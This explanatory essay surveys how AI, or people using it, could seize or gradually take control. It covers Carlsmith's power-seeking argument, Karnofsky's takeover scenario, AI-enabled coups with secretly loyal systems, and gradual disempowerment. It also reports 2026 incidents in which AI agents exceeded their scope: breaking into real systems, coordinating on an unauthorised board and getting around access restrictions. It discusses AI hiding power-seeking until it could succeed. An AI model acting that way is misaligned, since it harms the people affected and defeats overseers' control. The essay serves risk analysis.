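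Competition could also force change. A power that devotes a lot of resources to keeping its values fixed may fall behind one that will do whatever works, as many conservative states have done. This can't happen to a singleton, which has no rivals, but it could happen to an institution that controls only most of the world. Settling space would make it harder to keep values fixed. A colony ten light years away could rebel, and its government on Earth wouldn't hear about it for ten years. The founders could send identical AI systems to run every colony, but they would have to get those systems right before the first ships left.

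A more basic doubt is whether anyone can influence the distant future on purpose. Officials in Egypt's Old Kingdom, less than 5,000 years ago, could not have planned anything about life in 2026. Beckstead accepts that people can usually fix the problems they inherit, with two main exceptions. Future people may not recognise something as a problem because their values differ, or an old arrangement may be so entrenched that changing it is not worth the effort. Neither is easy to plan for, and he notes that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life.

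The reply is that the Egyptians had no way to stop their influence from fading, and lock-in would be one. This answers the doubt only if lock-in is possible, so it can't also be evidence that lock-in is possible. Karnofsky's argument for the importance of this century relies partly on societies that could be stable for billions of years, but he admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Ord's argument in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* is also conditional. He argues that if there is a chance humanity's values will be locked in at some stage, improving them beforehand could have effects for millions of years.

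But the stakes would be high even if control lasted only centuries. A government that nobody could remove for 500 years would rule about twenty generations for their whole lives, and it could last that long with a yearly risk of overthrow of about one in 700. Forethought suggests that people could postpone irreversible decisions, such as who owns the resources of other planets. That would be worth considering even if permanent lock-in were unlikely, because people could still make those decisions later, when they knew more.

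## How could AI, or a few people using it, seize control?

An institution that dominated the world might keep its position for a very long time, but it would first have to gain that position. A sudden seizure of power would require the ability to win, a motive, an opportunity, and opponents who fail to stop it.

Skill, motive and opportunity don't always occur together. Most national armies are strong enough to overthrow their governments, but they rarely try, because few officers want to and those who do can't be sure the rest would follow. Similarly, an AI system might have the skill to break into a power company's computers but no reason to, or a reason but no internet connection.

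### Carlsmith's argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out an argument that covers all four and gives a probability for each step. The argument concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives; and they understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. A system could have all three properties without being superintelligent, since it has to outperform the best people only at some tasks.

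Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
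| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise is that collections of specialised programs might do the work without any system that plans and understands power.

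The third premise is harder to judge because it is a comparison. Developers select AI systems for how well they perform in training, without directly controlling or fully understanding the objectives the systems acquire. Carlsmith nevertheless expects ordinary testing to catch many systems that seek power. The dangerous systems are those that hide their power-seeking and those so useful that a company accepts the risk. He thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might solve much of the problem.

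A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, so the fourth premise holds only if people see the warnings and respond too weakly. Even then, he thinks people would more likely than not stop the damage from growing into a total loss of power. He gives the last premise 95% rather than 100% because AI systems that took over could conceivably create a good future, though he wouldn't count on it.

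Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. By May 2022, his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Greater confidence about when AI will arrive can't fully explain the increase, because multiplying the probabilities would give only 7.9% even if the first premise were certain. But raising each of the first five probabilities by between 6 and 12 percentage points is enough to double the original result. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

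In the Alignment Newsletter, the researcher Rohin Shah reports that he filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he would now raise to about 4%. The two estimates are close, but both men multiplied probabilities for the same six premises, and that method may lower the result.

### Does multiplying the premises bias the result?

People who feel unsure about a premise tend to give it a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6%, while multiplying three gives 12.5%, so the answer can depend on how many premises someone divides the argument into. Carlsmith cites the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's discussion of this problem, which critics call the multiple stage fallacy.

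Multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, but it is hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and that a disaster takes three steps. Each step has a 20% chance of happening in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Someone who considers the steps separately would give each of them 50%, for a total of 12.5%. The correct answer is 26%, because if the first step has happened, the world is probably careless. The second step then has a 68% chance, and if it happens too, the third has a 76% chance.

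The same reasoning applies to Carlsmith's fifth premise. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably ignored several warnings and may ignore the next one too.

Carlsmith tried to reduce the bias by merging the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is still about 5%. This is a weak check, as he partly concedes, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also points out that merging premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions.

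Other biases may push his estimate up. Most of the people he discusses the subject with chose to work on it because it worried them, and detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong. The premises are therefore more useful than the 5% he gets by multiplying their probabilities. Two people who disagree about that figure can use the premises to find out whether they disagree about technology, motives or how governments would respond.

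### Why would an AI want power?

The argument that an AI system could have a motive to seize control relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that more money, more influence and no interruptions will usually help an agent achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. For example, an AI system whose goal is to cure a disease would benefit from more laboratories, and it couldn't continue its work if someone shut it down.

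In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to show that AI would seize control. It would also have to be true that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power, and pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

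He agrees that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. Developers once rewarded a system for the height of a red block, hoping it would stack the block on a blue one, but it learned to stand the red block on end instead. However, a flawed goal, such as valuing people drinking green tea slightly too much, isn't necessarily dangerous.

Thorstad also thinks language models understand people too well to pursue a single instruction at any cost. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model that answers a moral question well may still behave badly in the middle of a task.

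Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power is useful for most goals. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is based on counting the ways to assign rewards to outcomes. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in any of three places. If we assign four different rewards to these four outcomes in every possible order, shutting down is best in only a quarter of the orders, so in this sense staying on is better for most goals.

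Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. With 97 of these states and the same three places in the room, 97% of the orders would favour counting sheep. If the counting argument is sound, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it fails because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the original count wasn't a good guide to the agent's behaviour either. Developers also train systems towards particular behaviour rather than picking goals by shuffling rewards, and the theorem doesn't cover how that training works out.

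These objections are persuasive against the view that power is so useful that advanced AI would almost certainly try to take over. They weaken Carlsmith's estimate less, for two reasons. Thorstad asks for proof that catastrophic power-seeking is likely across a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's fourth premise requires it only of some systems in use. Carlsmith also gave both his third and fourth premises a substantial chance of being false.

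### Would it take a superintelligence?

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that a large number of AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity, even without the one system far cleverer than any person that is common in stories about AI takeover. He sets aside the question of motive by assuming that the AIs want to defeat humanity and work together.

His calculation uses an earlier report by Cotra and assumes that an AI able to do anything a remote worker can will arrive around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trained it could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That number equals 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then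 earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

The estimate is rough because it depends on how much computing power the AI needs to work at a human level. But if each copy needed ten times more than assumed, there would still be tens of millions of copies, more than the number of soldiers in any army.

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine many skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They would have no bodies here, but they could pay, persuade or threaten people into acting for them. The obvious defence against AIs in this position is to turn off their servers, but he expects that they would mostly behave well until they had servers that people couldn't easily reach. By then, businesses and armies would rely on them. He also argues that rival companies' AIs wouldn't keep one another in check if they cooperated against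 people.

That reply depends heavily on his assumption. AIs that different companies have trained for different purposes might not share any goal worth fighting for, and each side in a conflict might have AI help. His argument shows that AIs could gain a decisive strategic advantage through numbers, without superior intelligence, but not that they would act as one side.

AI could also take control before it was self-sufficient, by ruling the people it still needed to mine copper and repair power lines, much as kings depended on the peasants they ruled. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways to get human labour. But workers could refuse to run the power stations, so it would be harder for an AI that depended on them to keep control than to take it.

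### When people use AI to take power

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out cases in which people seize power using AI that does what they want. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. Thorstad's doubts about motive don't apply to these cases, because many people have wanted to rule.

The need for other people's help usually stops a few people from seizing control. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

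Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is only 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace seven of them, that chance rises to 51%. Real commanders watch what their colleagues do, so one refusal can lead to others. Replacing most of them with AI would also weaken that effect.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. If a president can give orders to AI soldiers and AI officials, nobody in the chain of command has to agree that the orders are legal.

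The second is secret loyalty. Someone at an AI company might train its systems to serve him while they appear to serve their users. An army that bought these systems could test them thoroughly and still miss the secret loyalty, because the systems would behave normally until he needed them.

The third is exclusive access. A few people might be able to use AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons while nobody else has anything comparable. This could happen if one company is far ahead of its rivals, or if only a handful of people inside the company can use its best system.

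Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, identifies heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that coups could happen even in established democracies. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. The first risk factor also depends on deployment, because a president can't use AI soldiers until the army has bought them. Exclusive access could become dangerous earlier, while the AI exists only inside the company that built it.

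AI systems that refused illegal orders could restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But someone would have to decide which orders count as illegal, and a leader who controlled the systems' training could change that decision.

An AI-enabled coup might also end with the AI in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post about the report, argues that plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control it, which would give misaligned AI an ideal opportunity. If the AI did hand over the country as instructed, the commenter adds, this would be a sign that people had succeeded in making AI obedient, though the outcome would still be bad for the people living there.

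### Tests of dangerous abilities

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion, an ability that both routes could use. In four experiments with 6,923 people in total, either an AI or a person tried to persuade participants in a text conversation. In the three experiments on British policy questions, AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition moved them by about 8. Extra coaching, which included practice against the AI, didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

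AI was also better than professional canvassers at getting people to give away real money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants also mostly could not tell when its claims were false.

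However, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. Donors had agreed to take part in a study and were deciding about at most a pound, which is very different from a general deciding whether to join a coup. A plotter may not need the persuasion to last if the decision takes only an afternoon. An AI that was only as persuasive as a good debater could also talk to millions of people at once. But no experiment has shown that AI can persuade people to commit serious crimes or abandon strong loyalties.

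In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate skills an AI would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. The best models tested could do many of the parts in simplified settings, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running. The Institute concluded that they were not yet a credible threat. Those models are now old, so the conclusion may not hold for current ones. However, success at separate parts tends to exaggerate how well a model would do at the whole task.

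More recent tests of simulated cyberattacks had more worrying results. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are evidence of how the model behaves as well as what it can do, but a simulation can't show how the attack would have gone against a real organisation whose staff were fighting back.

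### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

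METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Large numbers of them coordinated, as Karnofsky had assumed in his argument, but about 500 didn't join in, and those that did had a narrow purpose tied to their task. An AI with a stable aim of taking power would keep pursuing it after the test, and METR's finding gives little reason to think these agents had such an aim.

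The response was slow. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company's staff had misconfigured the tests, so the breaches partly reflect human carelessness. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

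These incidents weaken one part of Thorstad's case, because they show that models that can explain why an action is wrong sometimes take similar actions when working towards a goal. The incidents also support the less dramatic part of Carlsmith's third premise, that companies will build and use systems they can't fully control. They are much weaker evidence for his fourth and fifth premises, since no agent is known to have tried to gain lasting power over people, and none has withstood a determined effort to stop it.

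### Would people stop an attempt?

Carlsmith expects people to respond to failures, perhaps with product recalls, new laws, international agreements or bans. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build far fewer reactors, and most countries have avoided human cloning even though it might be technically possible.

There were signs of this kind of response in 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company paused all other tool-use training of its most capable models. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. By November, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The release could mean that the safeguards worked, or that competition had pressured OpenAI not to pause for longer.

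Carlsmith describes several ways correction could fail. If AI research speeds up, people will have less time to learn from each failure before the next system arrives. If safer methods cost more, careful companies will fall behind careless ones. An AI with long-term aims might also behave well for years because an attempt to take power would probably fail, then make the attempt once its chances improved. The incidents of 2026 can't rule this out, because they involved agents whose misconduct people eventually noticed.

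People might also notice the problem but decide that fixing it would do too much damage. If an AI had hidden enough copies of itself, removing them might require shutting down the internet or destroying most of the world's computers. Carlsmith suggests that governments might then agree to share power with the AI. He doubts that the arrangement would last, because the AI would still have reasons to seek more power and would have more opportunities to get it.

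## Could people lose control gradually, with no seizure of power?

People could lose control through a long series of ordinary decisions, with no attempted takeover to stop, as companies, governments and households each hand more work to AI because it does the work better. In this process, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence because institutions come to depend on them less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could permanently end human influence even if no AI system ever plotted to take over.

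### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give most people at least some of what they want, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more, though it is less visible, that institutions can't function without people. A café sells coffee its customers like because they have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century.

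States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials. Cultures depend on people too. In the past, an ideology that ruined its community of believers usually died out with them.

AI could weaken all of these ties. Employers could hire AI instead of workers, governments could use AI officials and soldiers, and AI systems could keep spreading an ideology however much it harmed its human followers.

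Competition would push institutions to hand decisions to AI. A company whose managers approve every purchase may lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. A country that insists on human commanders may fall behind a rival that doesn't. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

Laws normally restrain companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but companies and governments can also shape the laws and opinions that restrain them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that used AI to earn most of a country's income could do the same on a larger scale.

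Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer but have less and less say over what the economy produces or what the state does. In the more severe outcome they describe, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Predicting the severe outcome is a much stronger claim, since it requires both wages and redistribution to fail to give people enough income.

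Some critics think institutions already serve people badly. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a legal critique of AI regulation, argues that democratic oversight does nothing to reverse the inequality that private economic power creates. If so, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume, and elections do less to protect it.

### From wages to votes

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, including AI, at 20%. AI then triples output but halves total wages.

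| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 270 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 54 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

Before AI, the government would lose most of its revenue in a general strike, because machines stand idle without workers. If AI can keep businesses running, the same strike would reduce its revenue from 63 to 54, which is still twice what it collected before AI. It would also lose less revenue than before by neglecting schools or public health.

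Elections could continue while people gradually lost control. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones, until few people could follow how the government reached its decisions. AI surveillance might let the police break up protests before they grew. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient soldiers. If none of these could hurt it, voters would have to rely on its leaders being willing to respect the result.

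The same figures show that poverty isn't inevitable. The government could replace all the lost wages for 30 and have 33 left, more than its entire revenue before AI. *AI and the Economy* (2026) likewise argues that growth from AI could pay for more public services without higher tax rates. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether a government that could afford this would have reason to do it.

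Much of the new revenue might come from very few companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the owners of AI collect about an eighth of output if their mark-up stays fixed. Their share rises to about a quarter if they can charge more as automation spreads, and to almost half if AI also takes over a growing share of production.

Evidence for even the first step of this chain is limited. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and others, which found that AI development lowers labour's share of income across European regions. American payroll data show no widespread job losses so far.

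### Would governments behave like oil states?

The best evidence that governments neglect people they don't need comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil. Their governments hardly have to tax the public, and can use this revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, says that most people in oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Oman, where child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and was also under one ruler for decades, but where child deaths fell only from 263 to 109. They argue that rulers of oil states spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Oil income makes it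 easier for rulers to neglect their people, but they can still choose to spend it on welfare.

Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. This suggests that good institutions can protect people, but a commenter on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that applies the oil comparison to AI, points out that Norway differs from a country like Congo in too many ways to be sure that institutions made the difference. Comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea is more informative, though that still covers only two countries.

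AI differs from oil in ways that make the comparison both more and less worrying. Many of the countries that would earn the most from AI are already democracies, as Norway was when it found oil. But governments could stop fearing revolt if AI replaced the soldiers and police who might join one. They might also have less reason than oil states to develop their people's skills, because oil runs out and income from AI might not.

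*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI companies might relocate to avoid a tax or persuade politicians to write it in their favour. An oil monarch often owns the wells, which can't be moved, but an elected government that lived on taxes from AI companies could end up depending on those companies instead of its citizens.

### Earlier accounts of slow failure

The first scenario in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a related process, a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, while things that are harder to measure suffer. For example, a police force that used AI to reduce reported crime might lower the figure more by discouraging reports than by preventing crime. The official figures would improve, and voters would find it harder to tell that anything was wrong. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could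 Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says the most likely dangers involve a world where very few people understand the most important areas of activity.

This scenario depends on AI pursuing poor substitutes for what people want. But gradual disempowerment could also happen if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. For example, a company might want its AI to lobby against a tax, and the AI might do it very well.

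Christiano's second scenario is closer to a seizure of power. Training might accidentally produce AI systems that try to expand their own influence, and these could eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, which come from abrupt, large-scale events such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, from "accumulative" risks, which build up through smaller harms that make society less able to recover. Fraud, cyberattacks and job losses might each be manageable, but together they could destroy so much trust that a moderate banking crisis would lead to a permanent collapse.

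| Account | What goes wrong | Does it end suddenly? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's first scenario | AI pursues what people can measure | No |
| Christiano's second scenario | AI systems that seek influence spread | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Smaller harms weaken society | Yes, after a trigger |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | Not necessarily |

Concentrating on the most capable AI systems makes sense if the main danger is a decisive event, such as a seizure of power, but accumulative harms and gradual disempowerment can come from many ordinary systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of preventing a gradual loss of control would have to happen as society adopts AI, including making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

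### Can owners and taxpayers keep control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages, but he doubts that people in general would lose economic power. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them heavily.

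This protects people only if they own something. As Growiec and colleagues point out, everyone has one brain, so the ability to work is spread fairly evenly, but capital is not. On a scale where 0 means complete equality and 1 means one person has everything, inequality in the United States is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Davidson agrees that economic power would become highly concentrated, but he disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether the owners would lose power too.

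People might gradually lose control if nobody enforced their property rights. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that needs zinc and can buy it from people or steal it. The AI does better by trading if people can punish theft and would find it worthwhile to do so, but owning the zinc doesn't protect them if they can't.

Owners can also keep a legal title without real control. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how the government spends the money. And AI systems might acquire legal standing of their own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal identity for AI agents called an "A-corp", and considers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies in part that protections against some forms of disempowerment will have to be political.

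Redistribution is the obvious political protection. Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a share of productive capital, or paying everyone a basic income from taxes on capital. The cost might be manageable. In the model from *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), even a very wasteful transfer can turn a 50% fall in a household's consumption into a 250% gain if AI makes the economy rich enough.

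Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution makes the state responsible for supporting people. Those who once paid for the government would depend on its payments, so it would have power over them. Owning capital might be safer than receiving a benefit, because a government can stop paying a benefit more easily than it can confiscate shares. But someone who lives entirely on capital and loses it can't start again by earning a wage, as a worker who loses his savings can.

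In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that critics tend to rely on one part of society to correct another. They expect the state to correct the economy and culture to correct the state, but all three would depend less on people at the same time. This is a serious problem for any plan with a single safeguard, though several safeguards might still strengthen one another, especially if people introduce them early.

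### Would loyal AI protect its users?

Davidson's other main argument is that AI could warn people that they were losing control. If the AI were aligned, meaning that it did what its users wanted and told them the truth, the few dozen people who lead the dominant countries and AI companies would learn that they were about to lose power. Because there are so few of them, they could probably agree to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

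It is hard to decide whose wishes an institution's AI should follow. If a government's AI obeyed the president personally, it could help him become a dictator. If it served the institution, the president might gradually become someone who just signs what the AI prepares. Davidson asks why the president wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals. One possible answer is that he would accept a deal that kept him rich and powerful for life and left AI in charge afterwards.

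Davidson also tries to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries. People prefer AI that flatters them, and those who give it more freedom get ahead of those who don't. The people who get ahead then adopt beliefs that justify this, while careful people control a shrinking share of the world's resources. Davidson found this case more convincing than he expected. But it requires AI that is misaligned enough to work against people's interests and yet doesn't seek power. He doubts that this would last, because people would have millions of AI systems working on the problem.

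Even if Davidson is right, most people could still lose their influence to a few owners. His objection mostly changes who would end up in control. The outcome of this gradual route would then resemble that of an AI-enabled coup, though nobody would have broken the law to bring it about.

He also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, since aligned AI might be wiser and less selfish than politicians. This is possible, but people would still need a way to take the decisions back if they had misjudged the AI.

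### Would people notice and reverse it?

A slow process gives people time to understand it, and Davidson thinks they could respond better once it has begun than they could today. Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance and conflict that new technologies often provoke.

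People also act on what they expect. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who expected AI to take their jobs might strike or elect a government that banned it, long before most of them were out of work. Jedlička thinks this reaction could itself be a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity". English history offers some support for his emphasis on conflict. Kings lost power partly by force, not just by letting Parliament do more of the work. Charles I lost a civil war and was beheaded, and James II was driven out.

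However, those rebellions succeeded because the kings needed people to fight for them and pay taxes. Resistance might be much less effective once AI had replaced soldiers and workers. The change could also be hard to oppose while incomes were rising and public services were improving. If one country limited AI and its rivals didn't, the most powerful countries might be those whose people had the least influence.

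Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI, and limiting what AI systems may own. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around them the more they cost. They also propose AI delegates that would represent individuals, but admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes replacing the pursuit of growth itself, partly by capping resource use. That would reduce the pressure to automate, but it would require the same agreement between rivals.

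The timing of these measures may matter as much as their content. *Position* argues that governments should pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The argument applies to other safeguards too, because people have the most bargaining power while employers and governments still need their work.

### When economic change is the cause

If an AI system seized power suddenly, earlier economic change might have been a sign that AI was becoming dangerous, but it wouldn't necessarily have caused the takeover. Slower adoption by businesses would do little to stop a system that was already dangerous inside a laboratory.

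In gradual disempowerment, the economic change itself harms people by taking away their bargaining power, so slower adoption of AI would help directly. Workers' share of income also matters more than the growth rate. A country that grew by 10% a year but still needed its workers could be safer than one that grew by 3% and no longer needed them.

That share may give little warning, because bottleneck tasks can become more valuable as AI makes everything else cheap. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before it is complete. Workers would have the most bargaining power while their pay was still rising, when they might see little reason to use it.

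## Must the stages come in this order, and what would show which is near?

Gradual disempowerment requires the economy to change first, but a sudden seizure of power does not. A general with AI soldiers could take over a country while its economy was growing at 2% a year and nearly everyone still had a job.

Forecasters usually discuss the order of events as a question about "takeoff". AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for it are generally ambiguous.

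### The case that the economy changes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a slow takeoff from two premises: people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the best one, and a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still transform the world almost as much. If both are true, weaker AI will make economies grow much faster and armies much stronger before any system could dominate the world.

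He also proposed a test by which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, so Christiano's slow takeoff, which could be over in a few years, would be "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little warning there might be. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and that AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows 3% a year.

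| Year | Human output | AI output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this economy passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. But a government that waited for growth above 10% before acting would have only about three years until output was doubling annually. If AI output quadrupled each year instead of tripling, the economy would fail the test, because total output would have risen by only about two-thirds in the four years before the first year in which it doubled. With perfect substitution, a fairly small difference in how fast AI output grows determines whether the takeoff counts as slow.

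### Why control might be lost first

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is the wrong thing to measure. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It might come when a company finishes training a dangerous system, or years earlier, well before anyone sees a disaster. He expects it to be an extended period rather than a single day.

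Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but these may require different abilities and may follow them after different delays. Kokotajlo thinks anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why both the abilities and the delays would match.

He gives several reasons why growth might come later. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but it might be worth the money as the secret strategist of a political faction. Faster growth also takes time because it requires new products, factories and robots, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Finally, rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market.

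A misaligned AI produced by a faulty safety method might at first only need to help persuade officials that the method had worked, rather than conquer anything. Many respected people would probably be telling the officials the same thing.

Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. In an exchange on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader argued that growth was already high by historical standards in 1700. Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because that was when things first seemed to be speeding up, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. The example shows that conquest can come before rapid growth. It is weaker evidence that conquest would be quick, since European expansion took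 centuries and in the Americas depended heavily on disease.

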